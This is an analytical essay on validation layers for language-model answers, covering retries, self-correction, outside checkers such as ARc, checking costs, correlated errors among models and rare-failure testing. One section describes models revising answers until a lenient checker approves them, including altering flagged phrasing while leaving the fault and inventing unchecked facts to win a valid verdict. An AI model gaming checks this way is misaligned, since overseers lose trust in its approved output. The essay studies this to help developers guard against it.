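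Fixed sentences are harder to write when the verdict is neither yes nor no. If the refund depends on whether the jacket was on final sale, the message has to include the missing fact, as in "You can have a refund unless the jacket was on final sale." A developer can prepare such sentences for the common cases and send other cases to an employee.

ARc mostly avoids the problem because it tests a reply the assistant has already written, and the application can show that reply unchanged. The verdict applies only to that text, so if another model shortens the reply or translates it into French, the new version needs its own check.

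## Retrying, correcting and withholding failed answers

Suppose the online shop's assistant promises a customer a $130 refund for a jacket that cost $120. A checker compares the amount with the order and stops the message, but the customer still needs an answer. The validation layer has four options:

- *Retry.* Send the model the same question again and check the new answer.
- *Revise.* Return the answer to the model with feedback, such as "The refund can't be more than the price paid", and check the new version.
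- *Replace.* Take the correct amount from the order record and insert it into the message.
- *Withhold.* Give no automatic answer, and pass the case to an employee or show a fallback message.

Whether it is best to retry, correct or withhold an answer depends partly on how much the failed check reveals about the error. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting an error, locating it and correcting it as separate abilities. Comparing an amount with the order record does all three, because the record contains the right amount. A failed sum on an invoice shows only that some number is wrong. VeriCoT's labels identify the faulty step and describe the problem, but the model still has to work out the correction.

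Where code can compute the right value, replacing the model's answer is usually safest, because the model gets no chance to repeat its mistake. Levelbrook's *Never Trust the Model's Answer Key* (2026) gives the example of a physics problem about an object that starts at 18 m/s and accelerates at 3 m/s² for 11 seconds. The object travels 18 × 11 + ½ × 3 × 11² = 379.5 meters. If a language model writes the answer key and drops the ½, the key gives 561 meters, and an automatic grader marks down every student who answered correctly. Levelbrook therefore lets the model choose the numbers and the scenario, but uses ordinary code to calculate the answers. Microsoft (2026) describes a similar design for processing logs. Code copies each record from the source, and the model fills in only the fields that need judgment, such as which section of a report the record belongs in.

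A computed value can still be wrong if its inputs are wrong. For example, if the checker has matched the customer to the wrong order, it will replace the failed value with the price of a different jacket.

### Retrying until an answer passes

A retry can help when the model's errors are partly random, because the next attempt may avoid them. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, s the checker's recall, and f the chance that the checker passes a wrong answer. Each attempt has a chance ps of producing a right answer that passes, and a chance (1 − p)f of producing a wrong answer that passes. The chance that an attempt passes at all is

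q = ps + (1 − p)f.

Suppose the layer allows up to K attempts and the attempts are independent. The layer reaches the second attempt with probability 1 − q, the third with probability (1 − q)², and so on. Write B for the sum 1 + (1 − q) + … + (1 − q)^(K−1). Then

P(right answer released) = ps × B

P(any answer released) = q × B

Dividing the first line by the second cancels B:

share of released answers that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

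This share doesn't depend on K, so more attempts don't raise it. The formula is the same as the first section's precision formula, with different letters. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the share is 97.3% for a model that is right 80% of the time and 69.2% for one that is right 20% of the time.

Allowing more attempts raises the number of answers released. For 100 questions at p = 0.2, a layer that allows one attempt releases 18 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and withholds 74. If it allows ten attempts, it releases 66 right answers and 29 wrong ones, and withholds 5. The extra attempts give 48 more customers a right answer and 21 more a wrong one, all of whom would otherwise have reached an employee.

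Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on programming tasks. They had models write many solutions to each task, at least 200 on one of their two benchmarks, and ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the solutions that passed the benchmark's usual tests. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers from a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers, but passed because the usual tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models had a larger share of faulty programs among those that passed the usual tests. Many of these models could therefore never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they tried.

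The share of wrong programs among those that passed also rose with the number of attempts. The formula doesn't predict this for a single value of p, but real tasks differ in difficulty. Models solve the easy ones within a few attempts, so the later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing answer is more likely to be wrong.

The table shows the same effect for a shop where the assistant has p = 0.8 on half the questions and p = 0.2 on the other half. The figures are per 100 questions. The last column adds 1 point for each right answer and subtracts 4 for each wrong one.

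| Attempts allowed | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Withheld | Share of released answers that are right | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 5.0 | 50.0 | 90.0% | 25.0 |
| 2 | 61.0 | 8.2 | 30.8 | 88.1% | 28.1 |
| 3 | 68.4 | 10.5 | 21.1 | 86.7% | 26.5 |
| 10 | 81.6 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 83.6% | 17.6 |

Two attempts are best here. When Stroebl and colleagues gave a wrong program the same penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even though they assigned no penalty to making more attempts. If the penalty for a wrong answer is high enough, the best number is zero.

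In practice, attempts are also not fully independent. In the certification cases that Simpson and colleagues ran ten more times, the model gave the same wrong verdict every time, so retrying would not have helped. A model-based checker may also give different verdicts on identical answers. If it passes a particular wrong answer 10% of the time, it has a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten copies. A validation layer can prevent this by storing each of the checker's verdicts and reusing it when the same answer comes back.

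Producing a right answer is often easier than picking it out from several attempts. In a test reported in Hazy Research's *Weaver* (2025), a model made many attempts at each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. At least one attempt was right for 82.8% of the questions, but the most common answer was right for only 45.5%. Some of the right attempts were presumably lucky guesses, since the questions are multiple choice.

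### Whether models can correct their own answers

A developer without an outside checker can ask the model to review its own answer, but early evidence for this approach was discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had four models criticize their answers and try again, without telling them whether they had been right. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The researchers suspected that asking a model to review its answer pushed it towards choosing a different one.

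Earlier studies had reported gains, but some used the answer key to stop the reviews once the model was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on the everyday questions. Almost any method would do well under that rule, because it prevents the model from abandoning a right answer. Each question has five options, so replacing the model's wrong answers with random guesses among the remaining options for two rounds would reach about 88%.

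Other gains came from a poor original prompt. On one writing task, the review prompt contained instructions missing from the original prompt. When the researchers moved those instructions into the original prompt, the first draft scored 81.8% and the reviewed version scored 75.1%.

These models are now several generations old, and later results are more favorable. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the written reasoning of open-weight models and let them continue. The models, including some without special training for long reasoning, often corrected the errors before answering. A model that reasons at length may therefore already correct some of the errors that a separate review would catch.

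Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had models answer questions, then review and revise their answers without outside help. The benefit depended on the task and was largest on SAT puzzles, which ask for a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a list of conditions. These puzzles can be hard to solve, but checking a proposed solution only requires going through the conditions. The table gives four of their results as percentages of all questions. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

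| Task and model | Right before review | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT puzzles, Mistral Large | 34.6% | 32.5% | 2.1% | 65.0% |
| SAT puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 93.6% |
| BBEH multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5% | 15.5% | 8.5% | 23.5% |

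On the SAT puzzles, reviews removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Across the BBEH tasks, Stav and colleagues also found larger gains where answers were easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65), though they used language models to rate how verifiable each task was.

A formula from Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, helps to interpret such results. Write r for the share of wrong answers that a review corrects, and d for the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

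change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pd.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini corrected 19% of its wrong answers and made 52% of its right ones wrong. Its accuracy still rose by 7 percentage points because it had few right answers to lose. If r is the share of wrong answers corrected and d is the share of right answers made wrong, accuracy falls for any model that starts above r / (r + d), which is about 26% at Gemini's rates. At those rates, a shop assistant model that is right 80% of the time would lose more than 37 percentage points.

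Stronger models may also have a lower r. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports that weaker models corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggests that a strong model's remaining errors are deeper and harder to fix.

A checker can limit the damage by sending back only the answers that fail. It stops a share 1 − f of the wrong answers and 1 − s of the right ones, so the formula becomes

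change in accuracy = (1 − p)(1 − f)r − p(1 − s)d.

Suppose p is 0.8, and a review corrects half of the wrong answers and spoils a fifth of the right ones. Reviewing every answer lowers accuracy by 6 points. If a checker with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 selects the answers to review, accuracy rises by 7.4 points. Chen and colleagues tested using the model's own confidence to select the answers. They found almost no case where this helped in models with up to 12 billion parameters. The smallest models made many errors, but their confidence was a poor indicator of which answers were wrong. The larger models changed too few answers for the selection to matter.

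They also found that much apparent self-correction is format repair. In most tests, a program extracts the final answer from the model's text and marks the response wrong if it can't find one. A model that runs out of space on the first attempt and states the same answer clearly on the second therefore appears to have corrected itself. In 12 tests where the program often couldn't find an answer, these format effects were larger than the effects of changed answers. With two much larger models, reviews raised accuracy by up to 27.5 points, and none of the net gain came from changing a readable answer, though this part of the study was small. Some of the gains in the table above may have the same cause. A format check and constrained decoding would fix these failures without asking the model to reconsider its answer.

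### The case for outside checkers

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes LLM-Modulo systems, in which a language model suggests a plan and programs outside the model decide whether to accept it. Some of these checkers test hard requirements, such as a budget or the order of steps, and others may judge style. A controller combines their objections into a new prompt, and the loop repeats until every checker that tests a hard requirement approves the plan. The feedback can be a bare "try again", one error, a list of all the errors, or a suggested change to part of the plan.

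If the hard checkers in this design never pass a wrong plan, f in the retry formula is 0 and all released plans are right, whatever the values of p and s. A weak model then leads to more withheld answers but no false approvals.

Blocks World, a standard test in which a program plans how to rearrange stacked blocks, illustrates both points. GPT-4 alone solved about a third of the problems. With feedback from VAL, a program that checks plans, it solved 82% within 15 rounds. In a version with disguised names for the objects and actions, it solved only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a workable plan. But every plan the system released was correct according to VAL.

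GPT-4 did worse on a map-coloring type of puzzle when it checked its own solutions than when there was no check. It failed to recognize correct solutions and replaced them with wrong ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that language models can't verify their own work. The SAT results from 2026 count against this as a general claim, since models that reviewed their own solutions corrected many errors and made very few right answers wrong. The case for outside checkers doesn't depend on that claim, because a program that tests each condition of a SAT puzzle uses less computation and is more reliable than a model that does the same. The guarantee depends on the checker's rules and on a faithful translation of the plan into the checker's format. Language models help with both in an LLM-Modulo system, and any error they introduce can raise f above 0.

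Many questions have no such checker, but a model-based checker can still limit when a system changes its answer. Grainulation's *Verify, Then Vote* (2026) tested this with five small models that answered the same questions and cited sources. The system started with the most common answer and switched to another only if Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged that a cited passage supported the new answer. Claude was given one answer and one passage at a time.

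On 526 questions where some models were right and others wrong, the rule corrected 91 wrong answers and changed 12 right answers to wrong ones, raising accuracy from 71.5% to 86.5%. Grainulation had decided beforehand that the rule should spoil no more than 5% of right answers. The observed rate was 3.2%, but with so few cases the true rate could have been as high as 5.5%, so the rule failed the test. A revised rule kept the starting answer if a source already supported it. On the same questions with five new models, it corrected 73 answers and spoiled three.

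The passages mattered, since 76 of the 91 corrections disappeared when the researchers removed the cited text or replaced it with unrelated text. But Sonnet did even better when it chose among the answers with all the passages in view, getting 93.9% of the first group's 526 questions right. The main advantage of the stricter procedure is that it records why the system changed each answer.

### Revising answers with ARc's feedback

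Bayless and colleagues tested revision on policies from six businesses, after people had corrected the formal rules. Whenever ARc did not approve an answer, a language model rewrote it using ARc's explanation of the verdict. The share of answers that ARc approved rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. Success depended heavily on the starting verdict:

| Starting verdict | Approved within five rounds | Average rounds needed, if approved |
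|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% | 2.40 |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% | 1.45 |
| NoTranslations | 40.0% | 2.33 |
| TranslationAmbiguous | 24.6% | 1.71 |
| Impossible | 0.0% | None approved |

Satisfiable answers accounted for most of the overall gain. For these, the difference between ARc's two scenarios often shows a missing condition, so "You can have a refund" might become "You can have a refund if the jacket wasn't on final sale". If the rules contradict each other, as they did for Ryanair passengers denied boarding, rewriting can't help with an Impossible verdict. For ambiguous or untranslatable answers, the researchers found it more effective to correct the policy model, for example by adding a missing variable.

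The 46% is the share that ARc approved, which may differ from the share that was right. Revision can also introduce a new kind of error. If ARc reports that the refund depends on whether the jacket was on final sale, the model could write, "Your jacket wasn't on final sale, so you can have a refund", even though nobody has checked. ARc would take the invented fact as a premise and return Valid. To prevent this, the shop's program could compare every fact in a revised answer with the order record, and reject any that appear in neither the record nor the customer's question.

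### Revising towards a lenient checker

Repeated revision makes a checker's weaknesses more important. A faulty fresh attempt passes a lenient checker only by chance, but a model that is given the checker's objections can learn what will pass. For instance, if the model were told that a phrase such as "could you provide" failed one of AutoPyVerifier's checks, it could change the phrase and leave the fault in place. The value of f in the retry formula then rises from one round to the next.

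Bayless and colleagues compared several checkers on ConditionalQA-logic, the benchmark from their main accuracy test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 revised each answer until the checker approved it, for up to ten rounds. The last column covers the 14 questions that the documents don't answer.

| Checker | Approved at the start | Approved after one round | Approved after ten rounds | Unanswerable questions with an approved answer |
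|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc | 10.5% | 15.5% | 23.6% | 1 |
| Three model verdicts combined | 23.8% | 68.2% | 77.6% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, one verdict | 42.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 14 |
| FACTS Grounding, passage by passage | 38.7% | 93.1% | 100.0% | 14 |
| FACTS Grounding, JSON version | 53.6% | 93.1% | 99.6% | 14 |

Some of the increase probably reflects real improvement, since many of the starting answers were wrong. But three of the checkers ended up approving an answer to every one of the 14 unanswerable questions. ARc approved an answer to only one, partly because it approves few answers of any kind. At its overall approval rate of 23.6%, we would expect about three approvals among the 14, and the difference between three and one could easily be due to chance.

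The researchers also had other checkers judge the final answers, and the results varied greatly by judge. The soundness of the single-verdict Claude checker was 10.3% when judged by ARc, 56.3% by the three combined verdicts, and 80.8% by FACTS Grounding. ARc is a poor judge for this purpose because its recall in the main test was so low that it would probably have rejected most of Claude's approved answers even if all of them were right.

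The other two judges gave ARc higher soundness than Claude, at 89.9% and 93.9%. But soundness favors a checker that approves few answers. Precision, the share of approved answers that were right, can be calculated from the same figures. It was about 57% for ARc and 56% for Claude by the combined verdicts, and about 74% for ARc and 81% for Claude by FACTS Grounding. This suggests that ARc's lead after revision came mostly from approving fewer answers. It doesn't show that Claude was the better checker, because these judges make mistakes too.

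A developer can reduce the risk by limiting the number of rounds and by testing the final answer with a second checker whose objections the model never sees. People should also label a sample of revised answers, because error rates measured on first drafts may not apply to them.

### When to withhold

A checker that only accepts or rejects answers can't increase the number of right ones. At p = 0.2, the checker in the retry example raises the share of right answers among those released from 20% to 69%. But customers receive only 18 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 20 if the shop released everything.

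InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reports a November 2026 benchmark of six reliability layers, in which voting and self-correction did not recover accuracy and only withheld doubtful records. Deterministic checks did better than paid models. The first step, data extraction by a model, limited how many good records the system could deliver. The article recommends improving extraction before adding more checks, replacing generated values with lookups where possible, and tracking yield (the usable output that the system delivers) instead of accuracy alone.

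Feedback from ARc and VAL increased the number of approved answers, perhaps because it gave the model information it had lacked or overlooked. Voting and self-correction add no outside information, so they help less when the model has misread a document or doesn't know a fact.

The cases that a layer withholds are also harder than average. In the shop with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, 37 of the 50 answers withheld after one attempt are for hard questions. An employee who takes over these cases will need more time per case than the shop's average.

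The rejected draft is more useful to that employee when the model is more accurate. At p = 0.8, 8 of every 26 rejected answers are right, so the employee should look at the draft and the checker's objection before starting again. At p = 0.2, only 2 of every 74 are right, so the draft is mostly a distraction.

Sometimes the assistant can ask the customer for missing information instead of trying again or involving an employee. If the refund depends on whether the jacket was on final sale and the order record doesn't show it, the assistant can ask for a photo of the receipt.

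## What checks cost and what each added check gains

Every answer that a validation layer withholds takes up an employee's time, and this labor is often the largest cost of checking. Checking also delays answers, uses computation, and requires people to write, vet, and update the rules.

### Delay and computation

Checks written in ordinary code add almost no delay. Validating a short JSON output or comparing two dates typically takes less than a millisecond, and looking up an order in a database takes perhaps a few milliseconds.

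A model-based checker must read the policy and the answer before it writes a verdict. Geng and colleagues measured 15.4 milliseconds per token for an eight-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a one-word verdict takes a few hundredths of a second and a 200-token explanation takes about three seconds, plus the time to read the prompt. A checker that reasons at length before its verdict takes longer.

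ARc is even slower. Bayless and colleagues report an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds per check, which they attribute to the three model calls that translate the text. Each revised answer needs a new check, so checking alone takes 20 to 60 seconds for an answer that passes after three revisions. That delay is acceptable for email but probably too long for chat.

The computation itself costs little. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), an AWS article for startups, lists the price of ARc as $0.17 per 1,000 text units of 1,000 characters each. For answers of about 800 characters, 10,000 checks against one policy cost $1.36. The bill would be somewhat higher if AWS also charges for the customer's question or rounds each answer up to a whole unit.

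A model-based checker can cost more than that because it rereads the policy for every answer. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, 10,000 checks against a 5,000-token policy cost about $50.

### Writing the rules and keeping them current

Vetting the formal version of Ryanair's refund policy took Bayless and colleagues several person-hours. For the 274-page document in ARc's largest trial, a reviewer who spent a minute on each of the 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables would need 57 hours. Reading the rules one at a time also doesn't show how they interact.

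ARc includes tools that shorten this work. One program flags unused variables, contradictory rules and groups of rules unconnected to the rest. The solver can also generate test cases, such as "the item arrived 20 days ago and was on final sale, so there is no refund", and a person only has to say whether the company agrees. Because the solver derived the result from the rules, a disagreement means the rules are wrong. When people write test questions in ordinary English instead, a wrong verdict may come from the rules or from the translation of the question.

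Bayless and colleagues measured the effect of vetting by running ARc on 62 statements and answers about the Ryanair policy, before and after people corrected the rules. The items came from the policy itself, a language model and three people.

| | Right answers approved (of 44) | Wrong answers approved (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Before vetting | 11 (25%) | 2 (11%) |
| After vetting | 20 (45.5%) | 0 |

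(The paper prints 8.7% as the rate of false approvals before vetting, which doesn't match its own counts.)

The rise in recall is probably real, but with only 44 right answers tested, the true recall after vetting could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 60%. The evidence for a fall in false approvals is much weaker, because only two verdicts changed. If vetting had no effect and verdicts merely varied between runs, both changes would be improvements under the vetted rules one time in four. A checker that approves 15% of wrong answers would also approve none of 18 about 5% of the time.

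Only about a third of the items were new to the people who corrected the rules. If that third had a proportional share of the wrong answers, the independent evidence on false approvals comes from about six items.

A company can spread the cost of vetting over thousands of checks, but only while the policy stays the same. Suppose the online shop extends its return period from 30 to 45 days for the holidays. Until someone updates the formal rule, the checker rejects correct answers about returns on days 31 to 45. If the shop later shortens the period again and forgets to update the rule, the checker approves answers that promise refunds the shop no longer offers. Rerunning saved test cases after each change helps, though some of the expected results will have changed too.

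### A budget for 10,000 answers a day

Suppose the shop's assistant writes 10,000 answers a day, of which 9,500 are right and 500 are wrong. The shop could check them with simple code, with a solver or with people. The budget below uses these assumptions:

- A reviewer handles 50 answers an hour at $40 an hour, so each review costs 80 cents. These are Buliani and colleagues' figures. The reviewers make no mistakes.
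- Employees review every answer that an automated check doesn't pass.
- The code check compares dates, prices and order numbers with the shop's records. It passes 99% of the right answers and stops half of the wrong ones.
- The solver check passes 45.5% of the right answers, as ARc did after vetting, and 1.8% of the wrong ones, as in ARc's main accuracy test.
- Each automated check takes 40 hours to set up and two hours a week to maintain, at $100 an hour. Over the first year, that is about $39 a day.

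| Daily cost | Code check | Solver check | Human review of every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the check | $1 | $1 | None |
| Writing and maintaining rules | $39 | $39 | None |
| Reviewing wrong answers | $200 | $393 | $400 |
| Reviewing right answers | $76 | $4,146 | $7,600 |
| Total | $316 | $4,579 | $8,000 |
| Wrong answers that reach customers | 250 | 9 | 0 |

The code check prevents 250 errors for little more than a dollar each. The solver check prevents another 241 at about $18 each. Having people review everything prevents the last nine at about $380 each and takes 25 full-time employees. The right choice therefore depends on what a wrong answer costs the shop. A wrong delivery date may cost less than $18 in goodwill. Air Canada had to pay $812 for one wrong answer about a fare, although few such answers end up before a tribunal.

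Reviewing right answers that the solver check wrongly rejected makes up 91% of the check's total cost. Running the check and maintaining its rules costs $41 a day, the same as 51 reviews at 80 cents each. Reviewing false rejections costs more than that once the check rejects about 0.5% of right answers. At about 6%, it makes up more than half of the total cost, which also includes reviewing answers that really were wrong.

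At this volume, raising recall from 25% to 45.5% saves about 1,900 reviews a day, or $1,550, so vetting that takes several hours of an expert's time can pay for itself on the first day. At 100 answers a day, the same improvement would save about $16.

As the assistant gets more accurate, reviewers have to go through more withheld answers to find each error. They go through about 12 per error when 95% of the assistant's answers are right, and 56 when 99% are right and the solver check is the same. The shop would then have more reason to limit the solver check to promises of money and use simple code for the rest.

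Buliani and colleagues present much more favorable figures, comparing $80,000 for human review of 100,000 interactions a month with $13.60 for ARc. They leave out the cost of reviewing the answers that ARc doesn't approve. At 45.5% recall, having people review those would cost about $44,000 even if every answer were right. They also write that more than 99% of ARc's approvals were correct on the ConditionalQA data, whereas the figures in the ARc paper give 94.4%.

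A company can reduce the work of reviewing withheld answers by having the model revise them first, since revision greatly raised the share that passed ARc's checks. Three extra rounds of checks on every answer would add about $4 a day to the shop's bill, plus the cost of the rewriting, so the delay will probably matter more than the money.

### What a second checker gains

A second checker helps only with the errors that the first one misses:

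P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of wrong answers. Of the shop's 500 wrong answers, the first lets through 50. If the checkers' mistakes are independent, the second misses 5 of those 50, so 1% of the wrong answers get past both. If their mistakes overlap and the second misses half of the 50, 25 get past both, or 5%.

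The second checker also adds false rejections. If each checker independently rejects 5% of correct answers, the second sends about 450 more of them to review each day. Counting these reviews and the reviews of the extra errors it catches, the shop pays about $9 per additional error caught if the checkers' misses are independent and $15 if half are shared.

The shop could instead withhold an answer only when both checkers reject it. If the checkers make mistakes independently, this would cut false rejections from 5% to 0.25% but let through 19% of the wrong answers.

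*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports results similar to the figures for independent and shared misses. Two model-based checkers each missed 10.5% of forbidden actions by AI agents when used alone, and 5.2% when used together. One of them combined with a set of code rules missed 1.3%, even though the rules alone missed 13.4%.

### Shared errors in separately written programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some safety-critical systems run several programs written by separate teams and take the majority result, on the assumption that different teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program, from the same specification, that decides from radar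 data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

Each of 23 programs was right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults the researchers found affected more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers.

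Another shared mistake, about points on a straight line, made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first failed on every input where the second did, so on those 37 inputs each program would have been useless as a check on the other. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. It came from an earlier experiment at another institute, and they had rewritten it to remove the ambiguities that caused trouble there. They thought it more likely that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone and that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes first.

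*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Of 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many programs contained the same geometric error. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle through all three, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them.

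Taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures per million from 387 for single programs to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting a few bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. But the 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures to 419, because a vote can't remove an error that two of the three programs share.

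Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured the lost benefit in a larger study of programming tasks, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They collected programs from twelve models for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. For programs from a single model, that figure fell below 30%. Using different models helped more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

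### Shared errors between language models

Models from different companies also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, weaker models got too much credit, because wrong answers that matched the grading model's own counted as correct.

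The overlap in errors can be larger in a specialized field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied a task very close to consistency checking. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli converts the overlap in their errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

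effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors were independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and the annotators were split on some pairs, so a few of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible.

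Code checks can share errors too, if they use the same data as the output. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue in which a wrong total passed an arithmetic check because both came from the same faulty data and were off by the same amount. The shop would have this problem if its assistant and its checker both read the delivery date from an outdated copy of the database. A second check that used a different source, such as the courier's tracking record, would gain more than one that read the same copy with another program.

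An added check costs less if it runs only when the cheaper checkers disagree. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven models voted on whether programs were correct. Replacing one vote can change the outcome only if the vote was 4 to 3, so the system ran some software tests only in those cases and replaced one of the majority's votes with the test result. It tested 16.2% of the programs and raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%.

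Running the tests on every program and ignoring the models did better, at 87.6%, though the comparison favors the tests because they came from the same test suite that defined which programs were correct. Of the panel's 569 errors, 370 did not come from close votes, so a check that runs only after a 4–3 split cannot catch them. Software tests take little enough computing to run every time. The saving from checking only close votes could matter more for human review. At the same rate of close votes, the shop would pay for 1,620 reviews a day instead of 10,000, but any error on which the models largely agreed would reach the customer.

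### Testing for rare failures

A company that wants to promise a very low error rate also has to pay for enough tests to support the promise. If a system fails each test independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1% and n is 3,000, that chance is about 5%, so 3,000 tests without a failure support an upper limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. In general, n tests without a failure support a limit of about 3/n at that confidence level.

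| Upper limit on the failure rate | Tests needed, with no failures | Cost at 80 cents a review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $240 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $2,400 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $24,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | $240,000 |

A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 0.16%.

These numbers apply to the whole system's error rate. Measuring a checker's rate of false approvals takes more work, because only wrong answers count. If 5% of the assistant's answers are wrong, the shop has to label about 60,000 answers to find 3,000 wrong ones, which costs $48,000. Planting errors is cheaper, but they may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

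The tests also have to resemble actual use. *HIP-LLM* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile, which is the mix of tasks that users bring. Suppose the shop's assistant fails on 0.05% of delivery questions and 0.5% of refund questions. If one question in ten is about refunds, the overall failure rate is just under 0.1%. If refunds make up half of the questions after the holidays, the rate rises to almost 0.3%, even though the software hasn't changed. Reliability also depends on the number of tasks. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of answering 1,000 questions without an error is only 37%.

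*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) describes a way to measure rare failures with fewer tests. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Estimating that failure rate to within about a tenth of its value would take about 10 million random tests. The researchers found that failures cluster on certain inputs. They used school math problems in which the names and numbers vary, and counted a failure when the majority of several answers to the same problem was wrong. In one problem about colored balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

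The method works as follows:

1. The program picks values for each variable at random and runs the model on the resulting problems.
2. It looks at the problems that the model got wrong and makes the values in them more likely to come up again.
3. It repeats this for ten rounds, then mixes some uniformly random problems back in so that it never rules out any input.
4. It estimates the failure rate with a correction for the deliberate focus on difficult problems.

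The correction multiplies each failure by P/Q, where P is the problem's probability under ordinary random selection and Q its probability under the new selection:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum of (P/Q) over all failures in N tests

If a problem is ten times as likely to come up as before, each failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure.

In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer tests than random selection to reach the same precision. In the other cases, the savings ranged from almost nothing to a factor of 17. They were largest when failures were rare and concentrated on a few values. The method could also distinguish between models that looked nearly perfect. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and a Qwen model failed 0.061% of the time.

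The researchers estimated failure rates on three fairly small models. Most were 0.01% or higher, and none was a measurement of the 0.001% in the paper's title. The method needs some failures to estimate a rate. Where a million tests produced none, it could give only the usual upper limit, 0.00053% at the 99% confidence level. Each test used up to 24 answers from the model, so there were many more model calls than tests.

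The shop could use this method for refund questions, with the number of days, the payment method and the sale status as variables. The shop's formal rules would supply the right answers, so nobody would have to label them. But a mistake in the rules would go unnoticed. The values that cause failures would also show the developer where to add a check. The estimate would cover only questions built from the template, though, and customers phrase their questions in many other ways.

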